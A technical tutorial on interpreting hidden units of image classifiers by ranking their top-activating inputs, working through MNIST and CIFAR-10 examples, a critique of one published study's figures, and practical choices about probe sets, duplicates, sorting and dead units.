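# Reading the hidden units of an image classifier from the inputs that activate them most

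## Hidden units, readout weights and the idea of top inputs

An image classifier takes an image and returns a class, such as "the digit 3" or "truck". A neural network does this by first turning the image into a list of numbers, then computing the class from that list. Each number is the activation of one hidden unit, and the whole list is the latent representation of the image. Training determines what activates each unit, so people have to find out afterwards. One common way is to run a large set of images (the probe set) through the network, sort them by the activation of a single unit, and look at the images with the highest activations, which are called the unit's top inputs.

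### A classifier with one hidden layer

The simplest case has one hidden layer and two classes, say 3s and all other digits. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation*, who trained such classifiers with 60 and 40 hidden units, give a notation that carries over to larger networks. The input x is the image written out as a list of pixel values. Unit k has a list of its own, a_k, with one number per pixel. The network multiplies each pixel by the matching number, adds up the products to get a_k·x, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function:

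g_k(x) = sigmoid(a_k·x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_k·x))

The sigmoid squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. A large positive sum gives an activation near 1, a large negative sum gives one near 0, and a sum of zero gives exactly 0.5. A linear classifier then multiplies each of the K activations by a readout weight w_k and adds an offset b, which Chen and colleagues leave out for simplicity:

f(x) = w_1 g_1(x) + … + w_K g_K(x) + b

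The answer is "3" if the score f(x) is positive and "not a 3" if it is negative. The product w_k g_k(x) is unit k's contribution to the score.

Suppose a classifier for 3s has three hidden units, with readout weights 2.0, −1.5 and 0.1 and an offset of −1.0, and an image produces activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. The contributions are 1.8, −0.3 and 0.06, so the score is 1.56 − 1.0 = 0.56 and the answer is "3". The unit with weight −1.5 lowers the score whenever it is active, so its top inputs show what counts as evidence against a 3. The unit with weight 0.1 adds only 0.1 even at its maximum activation, so its top inputs might look very alike and still explain almost nothing about how this classifier recognises a 3.

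Training adjusts the pixel weights and the readout weights together. One of the losses Chen and colleagues use is that of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a margin. With y = +1 for a 3 and y = −1 for anything else, the loss on each training image is max(0, ℓ − y f(x)), where ℓ is the required margin. The loss is zero when the score f(x) has the right sign and is at least ℓ in size. The hidden units affect the loss only through f(x). It has no term that favors units responding to something a person could name, so whether they do is an empirical question.

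In a network with a single hidden layer, ranking images by a unit's activation is the same as ranking them by a_k·x, because the sigmoid increases with its input. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, note that the input of fixed length that activates a first-layer unit most is proportional to the unit's weights, so we can see what the unit responds to by displaying a_k as an image. A unit in a higher layer takes its input from other units, so its weights don't form such an image, and top inputs become much more useful.

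### Several classes, and other kinds of unit

One yes-or-no score is not enough to distinguish ten digits, so one-versus-rest classification gives each class its own binary classifier, which treats images of that class as positive and all others as negative. A new image goes to the class with the highest score. The binary classifiers may share their hidden units. For example, in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) computed 4,096 features for each region of a photograph and scored them with one linear support vector machine per class. If the classifiers have separate hidden layers, unit 7 of the classifier for 3s does not correspond to unit 7 of the classifier for 8s.

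Most neural networks learn all the class scores at once, from one shared latent representation. In *Lecture 8* of a University of Washington course, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) show a network with K pooled features and C classes, whose last layer is a K-by-C matrix with one readout weight for each pair of unit and class. A hidden unit may therefore count strongly for class 3, slightly for class 8 and against class 1. Only the difference between a unit's weights matters when comparing two classes, because adding the same amount to all of its weights shifts every score equally and doesn't change which class scores highest.

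A common alternative to the sigmoid is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses ReLUs. When images are ranked by a ReLU's activation, the top image can score far higher than the rest because the activation has no upper limit, and many images may tie at exactly zero. With a sigmoid, the highest activations cluster just below 1, so the order of the top ten images can depend on differences in the third decimal place.

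The larger image models in the studies that established this method are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records each filter's value at every position. The map of values from one filter is called a channel. Farhadi and Pratt give the example of a layer of size 128 by 13 by 13, which has 128 channels, each with values at 169 positions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel explain in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that researchers often treat each channel as one unit. To rank whole images by a channel, researchers must reduce its map to a single number, usually the highest value or the average. The two can give different rankings, because a small patch that strongly activates the channel raises the maximum a lot but barely changes the average.

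### MNIST and CIFAR-10

The running examples come from two small datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale. Each image is therefore a list of 784 numbers from 0 (background) to 255 (ink). According to *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, the training digits come from about 250 writers, none of whom wrote any of the test digits. Half of the images came from US Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so a probe set taken from the first few thousand is easier than the test set as a whole.

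Results on the same page give an idea of how much a hidden layer helps. A linear classifier working directly from the pixels got 12.0% of the test digits wrong, while a network with 300 hidden units got 4.7% wrong. Both results are from 1998, and later networks do far better.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each class has 5,000 training and 1,000 test images, and the classes do not overlap. The "truck" class includes only big trucks, and neither "truck" nor "automobile" includes pickups.

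The datasets differ in their backgrounds, which affects what top inputs can reveal about a unit. An MNIST digit is centred on an empty background, so anything a row of top inputs has in common must be in the strokes. A photograph of a ship usually contains water and sky as well, so a unit whose top inputs are all ships could be responding to hulls, to the colour blue, or to a horizontal line across the middle of the frame.

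### From single cells to hidden units

The idea came from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded the firing of single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining spots of light of various shapes into the cats' eyes. They studied 45 cells closely, for two to nine hours each. One cell responded weakly to a small round spot and not at all to a large one that covered its whole receptive field. A narrow vertical slit made it fire strongly, but the same slit turned horizontal had no effect. Hubel and Wiesel explained that light in a central strip excited the cell and light on either side inhibited it, and only a vertical slit filled the strip without spilling over.

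They reached this result by rotating and moving the slit, changing one property at a time and watching the response fade. Someone who sorts a fixed collection of photographs can't vary the input this way. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the line from these experiments to the study of artificial networks, where looking at the nine images that activate a unit most became the usual practice.

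Erhan and colleagues described the method for neural networks in 2009, but they could not say how many images to keep for each unit or how to combine them. They also warned that only part of each image might cause the high activation, and that it is hard to tell which part by looking. They responded by synthesising an image that excites the unit.

The method spread anyway over the next few years. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) defined it formally as a search through held-out images, which the network never saw in training, for the image x that most activates a given unit. They tried it on MNIST, searching the test images. One unit's top inputs were a mixture of 0s, 5s and 6s, and they described the unit as sensitive to a lower round stroke. Another unit's top inputs were almost all 2s, and they labelled it "upper round stroke, or lower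 straight stroke". Nearly every 2 has both strokes, so we can't tell from these images which one excites the unit.

Girshick and colleagues used the method on a much larger scale in the same year. They ran about 10 million image regions through their network. For one unit at a time, they sorted the regions by activation, removed near-duplicates, and displayed the highest. Some units seemed to respond to people or text, others to arrays of dots or shiny reflections. They avoided averaging the images so that the different kinds of input that activated a unit would stay visible.

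The method is still a standard part of the curriculum. Farhadi and Pratt taught it in January 2026 under the heading "Maximally Activating Patches". In their description, one picks a channel, runs many images through the network, records the channel's values, and shows the patches that produced the highest values. Researchers now often use the method as a baseline. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, describe it as a simple strategy limited by what the dataset contains, and they synthesise images instead.

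### Three claims behind one row of images

Suppose someone looks at ten digits listed as a hidden unit's top inputs, sees that all have a round stroke at the bottom, and concludes that the network recognises 6s by their lower loop. That conclusion combines three claims: these images activate the unit most (ranking), the unit detects what they share (detection), and the classifier uses that feature to decide the class (use). Each claim needs its own evidence, and the ten digits are evidence only for the ranking.

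The ranking claim is easy to establish from a sorted list of activations, but it holds only for the probe set used. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the most informative images for a unit may be missing from the collection. The top nine may also show only one of several things that activate the unit. They mention a face unit that responds to lions as well as people. If its nine strongest images all happened to be human faces, they would not reveal the response to lions. Szegedy and colleagues make the broader point that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its possible inputs.

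Detection is harder because it requires a name for what the images share and evidence that the unit is active when the named thing is present and inactive when it is absent. Top inputs provide evidence only about the images where the unit is most active. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a promising case, a unit that responds to airplanes in a network trained to classify scenes. On ImageNet photographs, a threshold on this unit's activation separated the two airplane classes from the other 998 with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else.

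Because airplanes are rare, most of the photographs that pass the threshold would show something else. In a set of 10,000 photographs spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, 20 would show airplanes. If the threshold misclassified the same fraction of airplanes as of other photographs, about 17 of the 20 would pass, along with more than 1,400 photographs of other things. The highest-ranked photographs could still all show airplanes.

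*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) supports this objection by comparing several measures of selectivity on units of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Even the most selective units missed many images of their supposed object, responded to many images without it, or both. Units in two other networks that earlier work had described as object detectors did no better. The two studies seem to disagree mostly about how reliable a unit must be to count as a "detector". Under either standard, top inputs that all show the same object are weak evidence that a unit detects that object reliably.

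Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the row helps people predict what the unit will do. They showed people nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least, then asked which of two new images would excite it more. With natural images as the examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those pairs were the easiest possible, drawn from the two extremes of the ranking. Performance fell sharply on pairs with less extreme activations, so people had mostly learned how the unit responds at the extremes.

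Even if a unit detects lower loops, looking at more of its top inputs won't tell us whether the classifier uses them. In a network with one hidden layer, we can start by checking the unit's readout weight and how much its activation varies from image to image. A unit whose activation stays near 0.8 on every image acts like part of the offset, however large its weight. A unit in the middle of a deep network has no direct readout weight, because its activation passes through further layers before it reaches the class scores. The more direct test there is to remove units and measure how much accuracy the classifier loses. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* measures accuracy on a class after removing the 20 units most important to that class, and again after removing every unit in the layer except those 20.

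A classifier can also use a unit that doesn't detect any particular feature. The unit can have a large readout weight and change many decisions even when its top inputs seem to have nothing in common.

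## A published example on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Most of Chen and colleagues' paper is about improving the training of support vector machines. Near the end, they examine two of the classifiers they trained, one for handwritten 0s and one for airplanes. They show the inputs that most activate some of the hidden units, next to those units' readout weights. Both classifiers have a single hidden layer, so this is close to the simplest case of the method. The paper dates from 2015 and was published in *Frontiers of Computer Science* in 2018.

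### The model and its training

A linear support vector machine computes its score directly from the input features. *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014), which reported the first results of this project, covered only linear machines and left latent structures to future work. The 2015 model adds the layer of sigmoid units described in the first section and keeps the support vector machine's hinge loss, max(0, ℓ − y f(x)).

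Dropout means deleting parts of a model at random during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them. People often delete hidden units, but Chen and colleagues delete input features instead. On MNIST, they set each pixel value to zero with probability q and multiply the surviving values by 1/(1 − q) to keep the average unchanged. With q = 0.2, a fifth of the pixels become zero on average, and the remaining values increase by a quarter. Deleting hidden units would discourage them from depending on each other. Without this, two units could perform one function together, or one could correct the other's errors, which matters when reading them one at a time.

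Training minimises the average hinge loss over all possible deletions, plus a penalty on large weights. That average has no exact formula, so Chen and colleagues minimise an approximate upper bound, treating each sigmoid as a straight line near the undamaged image. They cycle through three steps. The first gives each training image an importance, highest when the image's score is close to the required margin. The second finds the readout weights that best fit a target score for each image, multiplying each squared error by the image's importance. The third adjusts the pixel weights a_k by gradient descent. The targets make the squared error behave like the hinge loss. Without dropout, an image already past the margin gets its current score as its target, so it adds nothing to the gradient. An image that falls 0.5 short of the margin gets a target 0.5 past the margin.

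In the third step, the training images pull on unit k's pixel weights in proportion to its readout weight w_k, which helps explain the pictures. Every 0 that scores too low pulls the unit towards being more active on that image if w_k is positive, and less active if w_k is negative.

### Six units of the classifier for 0s

Chen and colleagues illustrate one of the ten one-versus-rest classifiers for MNIST, the one for 0s. They show six of its 60 hidden units, each with its readout weight, six of the inputs that activate it most, and a bar chart with one bar per digit.

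The bars are labeled "average probability", which the paper doesn't define. It most likely means the unit's average activation over the images of each digit, since a sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1 like a probability. If the 60 activations for each image had instead been rescaled to add up to 1, a typical bar would be about 0.017 high, but the charts' axes run to 0.4 or more.

| Hidden unit | Readout weight | Bar chart axis ends at | Published reading |
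|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.73 | 1.0 | predicts 0 |
| 11 | 7.21 | 0.6 | predicts 0 |
| 55 | 0.41 | 0.6 | neutral, represents all digits |
| 59 | −0.34 | 0.5 | neutral, represents all digits |
| 13 | −7.32 | 0.4 | separates 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 from 0 |
| 5 | −12.94 | 0.8 | separates 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 from 0 |

The table follows the paper's figure because the text of the 2015 version swaps two pairs of unit numbers, which makes its descriptions wrong for four of the six units. In the text, Chen and colleagues describe 55 and 59 as the units with very negative weights and 13 and 5 as the ones with weights near zero. The weights printed in the figure show the opposite, and its headings put 55 and 59 under "neutral" and 13 and 5 under "negative". Chen and colleagues also call the negative pair "the last two" and the neutral pair "the middle two", which matches the order of the figure, so only the unit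 numbers in the text are wrong.

The bar charts are more informative than the top inputs here, because the top inputs are only six images, while each bar averages the unit's activation over every image of a digit, including those on which the unit is barely active. The charts are easy to misread, though, because their axes have different scales. A bar that fills the chart means an average activation of 1.0 for unit 2 and only 0.4 for unit 13.

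Multiplying the value at the end of the axis by the readout weight gives a limit on a unit's average contribution for any digit. Unit 13 lowers the average score of a digit by at most 2.9, and unit 5 by at most 10.4. Unit 55 adds at most 0.25. Since the required margin ℓ is at least 1, unit 5 can determine the answer on many images, but unit 55 can do so only when the other contributions nearly cancel out.

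The negative units are the most interesting of the six because their readings cover a group of digits. A unit that is active on 2s, 3s, 5s, 7s and 8s and quiet on 0s lowers the score of exactly those five digits. Chen and colleagues name the digits but don't propose a feature they share. A stroke through the middle of the frame, where a 0 is empty, wouldn't explain the group, because 1s and 4s usually have ink there too and aren't in it. They could have looked for a shared feature by displaying each unit's pixel weights as an image, since this classifier takes raw pixels as input.

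Units 55 and 59 may have learned very little. A sigmoid gives 0.5 when its input sum is zero, and axes that end at 0.6 and 0.5 would fit averages close to 0.5 for every digit. Training makes this fairly likely, because when w_k is small, the images barely change the unit's pixel weights, while the penalty on large weights keeps shrinking them. If that happened here, the six top inputs of unit 55 scored only slightly higher than thousands of other digits, and there is no pattern in them worth looking for. The size of the units' pixel weights would show whether it did, but the paper doesn't report it.

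### What the CIFAR-10 classifier receives as input

For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues list 8,192 input features, far more than the 3,072 pixel values of an image. They say that they follow the setup of earlier work, and one of the two papers they cite for it explains the number. As van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues describe in *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features* (2013), the features are counts of small image patches. (The Chen of that paper is Minmin Chen, and the first author of the 2015 paper is Ning Chen.)

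Van der Maaten and colleagues first whitened the training images, transforming the pixel values to remove the correlations between them. They then took patches of 7 by 7 pixels and sorted them into 2,048 clusters of similar patches, each with a typical patch, or prototype, at its centre. To describe an image, they slid a 7 by 7 window across it one pixel at a time and noted the nearest prototype at each position. They then divided the image into four quadrants and counted how often each prototype occurred in each quadrant, which gave 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 counts. The window fits at 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so at least 7,516 of the counts are zero for any image.

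If two photographs have the same counts, each hidden unit has the same activation on both, even if the patches are arranged differently within each quadrant. The outline of an airplane is much larger than 7 pixels, so it reaches a hidden unit only through the patches it produces. A unit whose top inputs are all airplanes might be responding to smooth sky in the upper quadrants and long straight edges in the lower ones. Because we see whole photographs when we look at the row of top inputs, we can easily assume the unit uses information it never received.

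It also changes what the hidden layer has to do, as the error rates show. These results are from 2015 and cover all ten classes. Later networks make far fewer mistakes.

| Model | No dropout | Dropout 0.2 | Dropout 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no hidden units | 32.2% | 29.1% | 29.3% |
| 10 hidden units | 29.2% | 28.7% | 28.5% |
| 20 hidden units | 29.1% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| 30 hidden units | 28.9% | 26.9% | 26.6% |
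| 40 hidden units | 28.8% | 26.8% | 26.5% |

At a dropout level of 0.2, adding 40 hidden units lowers the error from 29.1% to 26.8%. On the 10,000 test images, that is about 230 fewer mistakes than the linear model makes, a reduction of 8%. Adding ten hidden units prevents only about 40 mistakes, which is too few to mean much. The error is about the same with dropout and no hidden units (29.1%) as with 40 hidden units and no dropout (28.8%). A linear classifier can already get 71% of the images right from the patch counts, so most of the accuracy comes from the counts themselves rather than from how the hidden units recombine them.

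Chen and colleagues report MNIST errors only as curves, from an experiment where they deleted random pixels from the test digits. The models with hidden units did clearly better than the linear ones, and dropout training helped them consistently once more than 20% of the pixels were missing. They chose the dropout level separately for each share of deleted pixels. They don't give the dropout level of the classifier in the pictures or say how often it mistakes another digit for a 0.

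### Twelve units of the classifier for airplanes

The second set of pictures comes from the classifier that separates airplanes from the other nine classes, with 40 hidden units. This time Chen and colleagues plot all 40 readout weights from highest to lowest, which they don't do for MNIST, and show the top inputs of twelve units in three groups:

| Group | Hidden units | Classes among the top inputs |
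|---|---|---|
| Positive weights | 2, 17, 19, 27 | airplane |
| Weights near zero | 16, 3, 40, 4 | automobile, truck, bird, cat, horse and others |
| Negative weights | 13, 1, 10, 11 | automobile, truck, ship, cat |

The top inputs of the positive units are clearly related to the class. One image in ten is an airplane, so six images drawn at random would all be airplanes about once in a million draws. It is much harder to tell from the photographs alone which of the other units count against "airplane" and which hardly count at all. Automobiles, trucks and cats appear in both groups, and a row without airplanes is unsurprising when 90% of the images aren't airplanes. The readout weights show which group a unit belongs to.

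There are no bar charts for CIFAR-10, so the classes in the table are based on the top inputs alone. The text also assigns classes to each group as a whole, so we can't tell how the classes are divided among its units. Unit 13's top inputs might all be trucks and unit 1's all cats, in which case each unit would help to reject one class. Alternatively, all four negative units might have the same mixture of classes among their top inputs and do roughly the same thing.

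The weights are also much smaller than in the MNIST classifier. All 40 lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so no unit can change the score by more than 0.2, even at its maximum activation. Ignoring the offset, an airplane needs at least five active units with positive weights to reach the required margin of at least 1. On MNIST, unit 2 can reach that margin alone with an activation of 0.06. A single row of top inputs therefore explains much less about an airplane decision than about a decision on a 0. We would have to understand many units together to explain why the classifier accepts one photograph and rejects another.

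### How far the pictures support the three claims

Chen and colleagues conclude that the hidden units are discriminative and predictive. How well their evidence supports this depends partly on how they chose what to show. The six MNIST units are 10% of the hidden units in their binary classifier, and the twelve CIFAR-10 units are 30% of those in theirs. But each binary classifier learns its own hidden layer, so the full models have 600 and 400 hidden units, of which the units shown are 1% and 3%.

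The paper doesn't explain how the units were chosen. The CIFAR-10 units seem to come from the two ends and the middle of the sorted weights, which would be a sensible rule if applied strictly. There is no such hint for MNIST, where units 2 and 11 could have the two highest weights or just the neatest pictures. The choice of classifiers looks less worrying because zero and airplane are the first classes in their datasets, which suggests convenience more than a search for good examples.

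The paper also doesn't say whether the ranked images came from the training or test set. It ranks them by the expected value of the activation. Under the approximation used in training, this equals the activation on the undamaged image, so the random deletions don't change the order.

The pictures therefore support the ranking claim, though for a probe set that nobody else can reconstruct with certainty.

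Chen and colleagues barely claim that units detect particular features. Their readings name classes, such as "0" or "airplane", and never a stroke, a texture or a shape. The MNIST bar charts are good evidence of class selectivity, meaning that some units are more active on certain digits, but they don't show what in the image causes it. Training pushes every unit with a positive weight to be active on the positive class, so the match between positive weights and top inputs from that class is less impressive than it looks. Airplanes were to be expected for units 2, 17, 19 and 27. The paper doesn't include a comparison with random directions, which would show how orderly the rows look for untrained directions.

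The evidence that the classifier uses its hidden units is stronger for MNIST than one might expect from so small a study. Unit 2 has a large readout weight and its average activation varies between digits, so it clearly moves the score. The classifier may not need unit 2, however, since some of the 54 units not shown may carry the same evidence. Chen and colleagues didn't run the ablation needed to test this. For the airplane classifier, the evidence that any unit moves the score is incomplete, because the paper doesn't show how much any unit's activation varies between classes. A unit's top inputs could all be clear images of airplanes even if its activation were almost constant.

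## Choosing which inputs to rank and which to show

Two people can rank inputs for the same hidden unit and get different rows of images. They may have used different probe sets, sorted by different numbers, or picked differently from the sorted list. For one unit, the procedure is short:

```
choose a probe set, and set some images aside for later tests
for each image x in the probe set:
    g[x]     = the unit's activation on x
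    score[x] = the number to sort by
if g hardly varies: record that and stop
sort the images by score, highest first
top    = the n highest, skipping near-duplicates
bottom = the n lowest, skipping near-duplicates
middle = n random images from each range of ranks in between
show every image with its activation and its class
```

### The probe set

Held-out images are a safer default than training images. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so the top training images show how a unit behaves on images where training has already corrected most of the classifier's errors. Held-out images are more likely to include revealing exceptions, such as a ship that strongly activates a unit whose other top inputs are airplanes.

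Training images are more likely to include rare kinds of input because there are more of them. CIFAR-10, for example, has five times as many training images as test images. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) collect each unit's top inputs from ImageNet's training images and then measure their results on separate validation images. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) use only validation images, with 70% for working out what a unit responds to, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing the answer. Both groups keep some images out of the ranking, because testing a unit's name on the images used to choose it proves little. With the 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, one could rank 7,000 and keep 3,000 for testing.

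The mixture of classes in the probe set also affects which inputs rank highest. Suppose a unit exceeds a high activation threshold on 2% of airplanes and 1% of other images. In CIFAR-10's test set, that makes 20 airplanes and 90 other images, so most of the top 110 inputs are not airplanes, although an airplane is twice as likely to activate the unit. In a probe set of 1,000 airplanes and 1,000 other images, the same threshold would pass 20 airplanes and 10 others. Both mixtures are reasonable, since equal numbers of all ten classes match the test set, while equal numbers of airplanes and non-airplanes match the yes-or-no question that the classifier answers. But a reader has to know which mixture a row was drawn from to judge whether three airplanes out of six are many. MNIST's test set is already slightly unbalanced, with 1,135 ones and 892 fives.

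A ranking can show only the kinds of images that the probe set contains. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* builds its display from a million ImageNet training photographs, so the display contains only activations that occur in those photographs. CIFAR-10 leaves out pickup trucks, so we can't use its images to learn whether a unit that responds to trucks also responds to pickups.

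### Near-duplicates in CIFAR-10

Two copies of one photograph produce almost the same activation, so they rank next to each other and the second wastes a place in a short row of images. Barz and Denzler (2019) searched CIFAR-10 for such copies in *Do we train on test data?* They trained a small convolutional network, used its features to find the training image closest to each test image, and had one annotator inspect the pairs in order of distance. The annotator stopped after 20 consecutive pairs that showed different things.

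They found 286 duplicates of test images in the training set and 39 within the test set itself, together 3.25% of the test images. None were exact copies, and most were the same photograph with different colours, position or scale. Frogs had 59 duplicates, automobiles 55 and airplanes 47, but trucks had only 14 and cats 11.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* that about 800 test images, or 8%, have a near-duplicate in the training set. They counted any pair that shows the same object in the same pose, which seems to be a looser standard.

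The 39 copies within the test set matter little to someone who ranks only test images. Ranking training and test images together brings in hundreds of duplicate pairs. Barz and Denzler didn't look for duplicates within the training set, so the risk of ranking training images alone is unknown.

Duplicates also make it harder to call the test images held-out. A ResNet-110 network misclassified 5.3% of the whole test set but none of the test images with a copy in the training set. The easiest solution is to use ciFAIR-10, Barz and Denzler's corrected test set, which replaces the duplicates with new images.

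Automatic filters are less reliable than checking for duplicates by eye. Barz and Denzler inspected pairs by hand because a simple distance threshold would have flagged many pairs that weren't duplicates. A filter that uses the latent representation under study is worse, because it would remove different photographs that the network treats alike, which are what a row of top inputs should reveal. For a row of six, it is enough to look at the images and replace any second copy with the next image in the ranking.

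### Which number to sort by

Sorting by activation works badly for a sigmoid unit when many images share the highest value. In the 32-bit number format common in neural network software, sigmoid(z) rounds to exactly 1 once the input sum z passes about 17. Images beyond that point tie, and the software orders them by something irrelevant, such as their position in the file. Sorting by z separates them and leaves the rest of the order unchanged.

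The differences recovered by ranking on z may barely affect the classifier's score, though. Between z = 8 and z = 20, the activation rises by only 0.0003. Even for unit 2 of the classifier for 0s, which has a readout weight of 17.73, this rise adds just 0.006 to the score. If several hundred digits lie in this range, the six with the highest z are no better as examples than any other six, and a random sample from the whole group is more representative.

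A ReLU's ties are at the low end of the ranking, where its output is zero. Sorting by the sum that goes into the ReLU would order these images, but the next layer receives the same zero from all of them. A random sample of them therefore represents the low end better than the images with the lowest sums.

The best score for a channel in a convolutional network is the value that the next step of the network receives. Oikarinen and Weng use the mean over all positions. This suits the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, because the network averages each channel there before applying the readout weights. They follow the same principle for vision transformers, which process an image as patches plus one extra position that collects information for the classifier. In the last block, they record only the activation at the extra position because the classifier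 receives nothing else.

Ranking images by a channel's maximum activation is more useful than ranking them by its mean for finding the part of the image that activates the channel. Suppose the channel's map has 8 by 8 positions. An image that produces a value of 8 at one position and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.125. An image that produces 0.5 everywhere has a mean of 0.5, so it ranks above the first image by the mean, although its maximum is much lower.

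Bağcı and colleagues rank single positions rather than whole images, so a photograph can appear several times among a unit's top inputs. This helps if its parts show different things. But if only six inputs are shown, one photograph of a striped wall could fill all six places, so it is usually better to keep only the position in each image that activates the unit most.

Once the position is known, one can crop the image to the patch responsible. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this with each unit's top 20 images to remove irrelevant background. Cropping helps little in a deep layer, where the activation at one position may depend on most of a 32 by 32 photograph. Cropping also can't separate properties that occur in the same place. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show two features of a vision model that are active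 on nearly the same regions of the same photographs, although one concerns the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit sums over the whole image, so it has no separate positions. On MNIST, multiplying each pixel's value by the unit's weight for that pixel shows which ink raised the sum and which lowered it.

### Units with nothing to show

Ranking inputs by activation produces a top set even for a unit that never responds. Oikarinen and Weng call a unit dead if its activation stays below 0.01 on the whole probe set. They found no dead units in the layers they checked in three convolutional networks, but in two vision transformers 5.27% and 6.57% of the units were dead. In another transformer, ViT-L/16, every unit they checked in the last block was dead, and deleting the entire block did not affect accuracy.

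A sigmoid unit that has learned nothing stays near 0.5 rather than going silent. Multiplying the spread of a unit's activations (for example, the 99th percentile minus the 1st) by the size of its readout weight gives a check that works for both kinds of unit. If the result is tiny, the unit hardly affects the score and its top inputs aren't worth interpreting.

Ji and colleagues instead divide the 99th percentile by the median and keep units with a ratio above 10. This selects units that are weakly active on most images and strongly active on a few. To test the selection, they generated images from each unit's description and measured how often the images strongly activated the unit. The rate fell from 86% to 78% without the selection step, but varying the threshold between 4 and 12 made almost no difference. The ratio doesn't suit sigmoid units, because their activations can't exceed 1.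 A unit with a median activation of 0.5 can't have a ratio above 2, however well it separates the classes.

Printing the activations beside the images makes such problems visible. A row labelled 0.53, 0.53, 0.52 tells the reader not to look for a pattern if the unit's average is 0.50. The values also show how fast the response falls. For one unit in the last stage of ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng print these ranges next to the example images:

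| Position in the ranking | Activations |
|---|---|
| Highest 0.01% | 6.37 to 7.84 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 4.59 to 6.37 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 2.88 to 4.59 |
| 1% to 10% | 1.13 to 2.88 |

An image that barely makes the top tenth activates this unit about a seventh as much as the highest-ranked image does. Without the activation values, a reader might think both are equally good examples.

### Why both ends of the ranking are needed

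For a sigmoid unit, it is arbitrary which end of the ranking is the top. The sigmoid has the property that sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), and multiplying by the readout weight w gives:

w · sigmoid(z) = w − w · sigmoid(−z)

The right-hand side describes a different unit. Its pixel weights have the opposite signs, so its input sum is −z. Its readout weight is −w, and the constant w is added to the offset b. Replacing the original unit with this one leaves the classifier's score for every possible image unchanged, but the images that activated the original unit least now activate the new one most.

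In the three-unit classifier for 3s from the first section, the unit with weight −1.5 had an activation of 0.2, and the score was 0.56. Flipping that unit changes its activation to 0.8, its weight to +1.5 and the offset from −1.0 to −2.5. The other two contributions stay the same, so the score is still 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.06 − 2.5 = 0.56.

Little in training favours either version. The loss depends only on the score, and a penalty on the squares of the weights is the same for a weight and its negative. Only the offset differs, so training can favour one version if it penalises the offset or if the model has no offset. Otherwise, the random starting weights may determine which version the model learns.

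Unit 5 of Chen and colleagues' classifier for 0s has a weight of −12.94 and supposedly separates 2s, 3s, 5s, 7s and 8s from 0s. Someone who saw only its top inputs would describe it as a detector of those five digits that counts against a 0. If training had produced the flipped version, with a weight of +12.94, the same person would see 0s and any other digits that barely activate the original unit, and would describe a unit that supports a 0. Both descriptions fit the same classifier. The published description applies to both versions because it names the digits on both sides of the separation.

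The percentile ratio fails this test. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.99 on 98% of images and 0.01 on the rest. Its ratio of 99th percentile to median is 1, so Ji and colleagues' rule would discard it. The flipped unit has a ratio of 99 and would pass easily. The spread between the 1st and 99th percentiles is the same for both units.

The argument doesn't apply to ReLUs, because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). The extra z varies from image to image, so the offset can't absorb it. A ReLU therefore has a real "off" end, where it contributes nothing.

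Images from that end still help people and models work out what the unit responds to, as Gu and colleagues found in an experiment with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a latent representation as a longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, in the hope that each number will have a single meaning. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, received examples for one feature and had to predict which of two new photographs would activate it more. The photographs were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature's activation, and random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

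| Photographs, vision model | High-activation examples only | High and low examples |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| Birds (CUB), DINOv3 | 64.3% | 70.3% |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7% | 76.9% |

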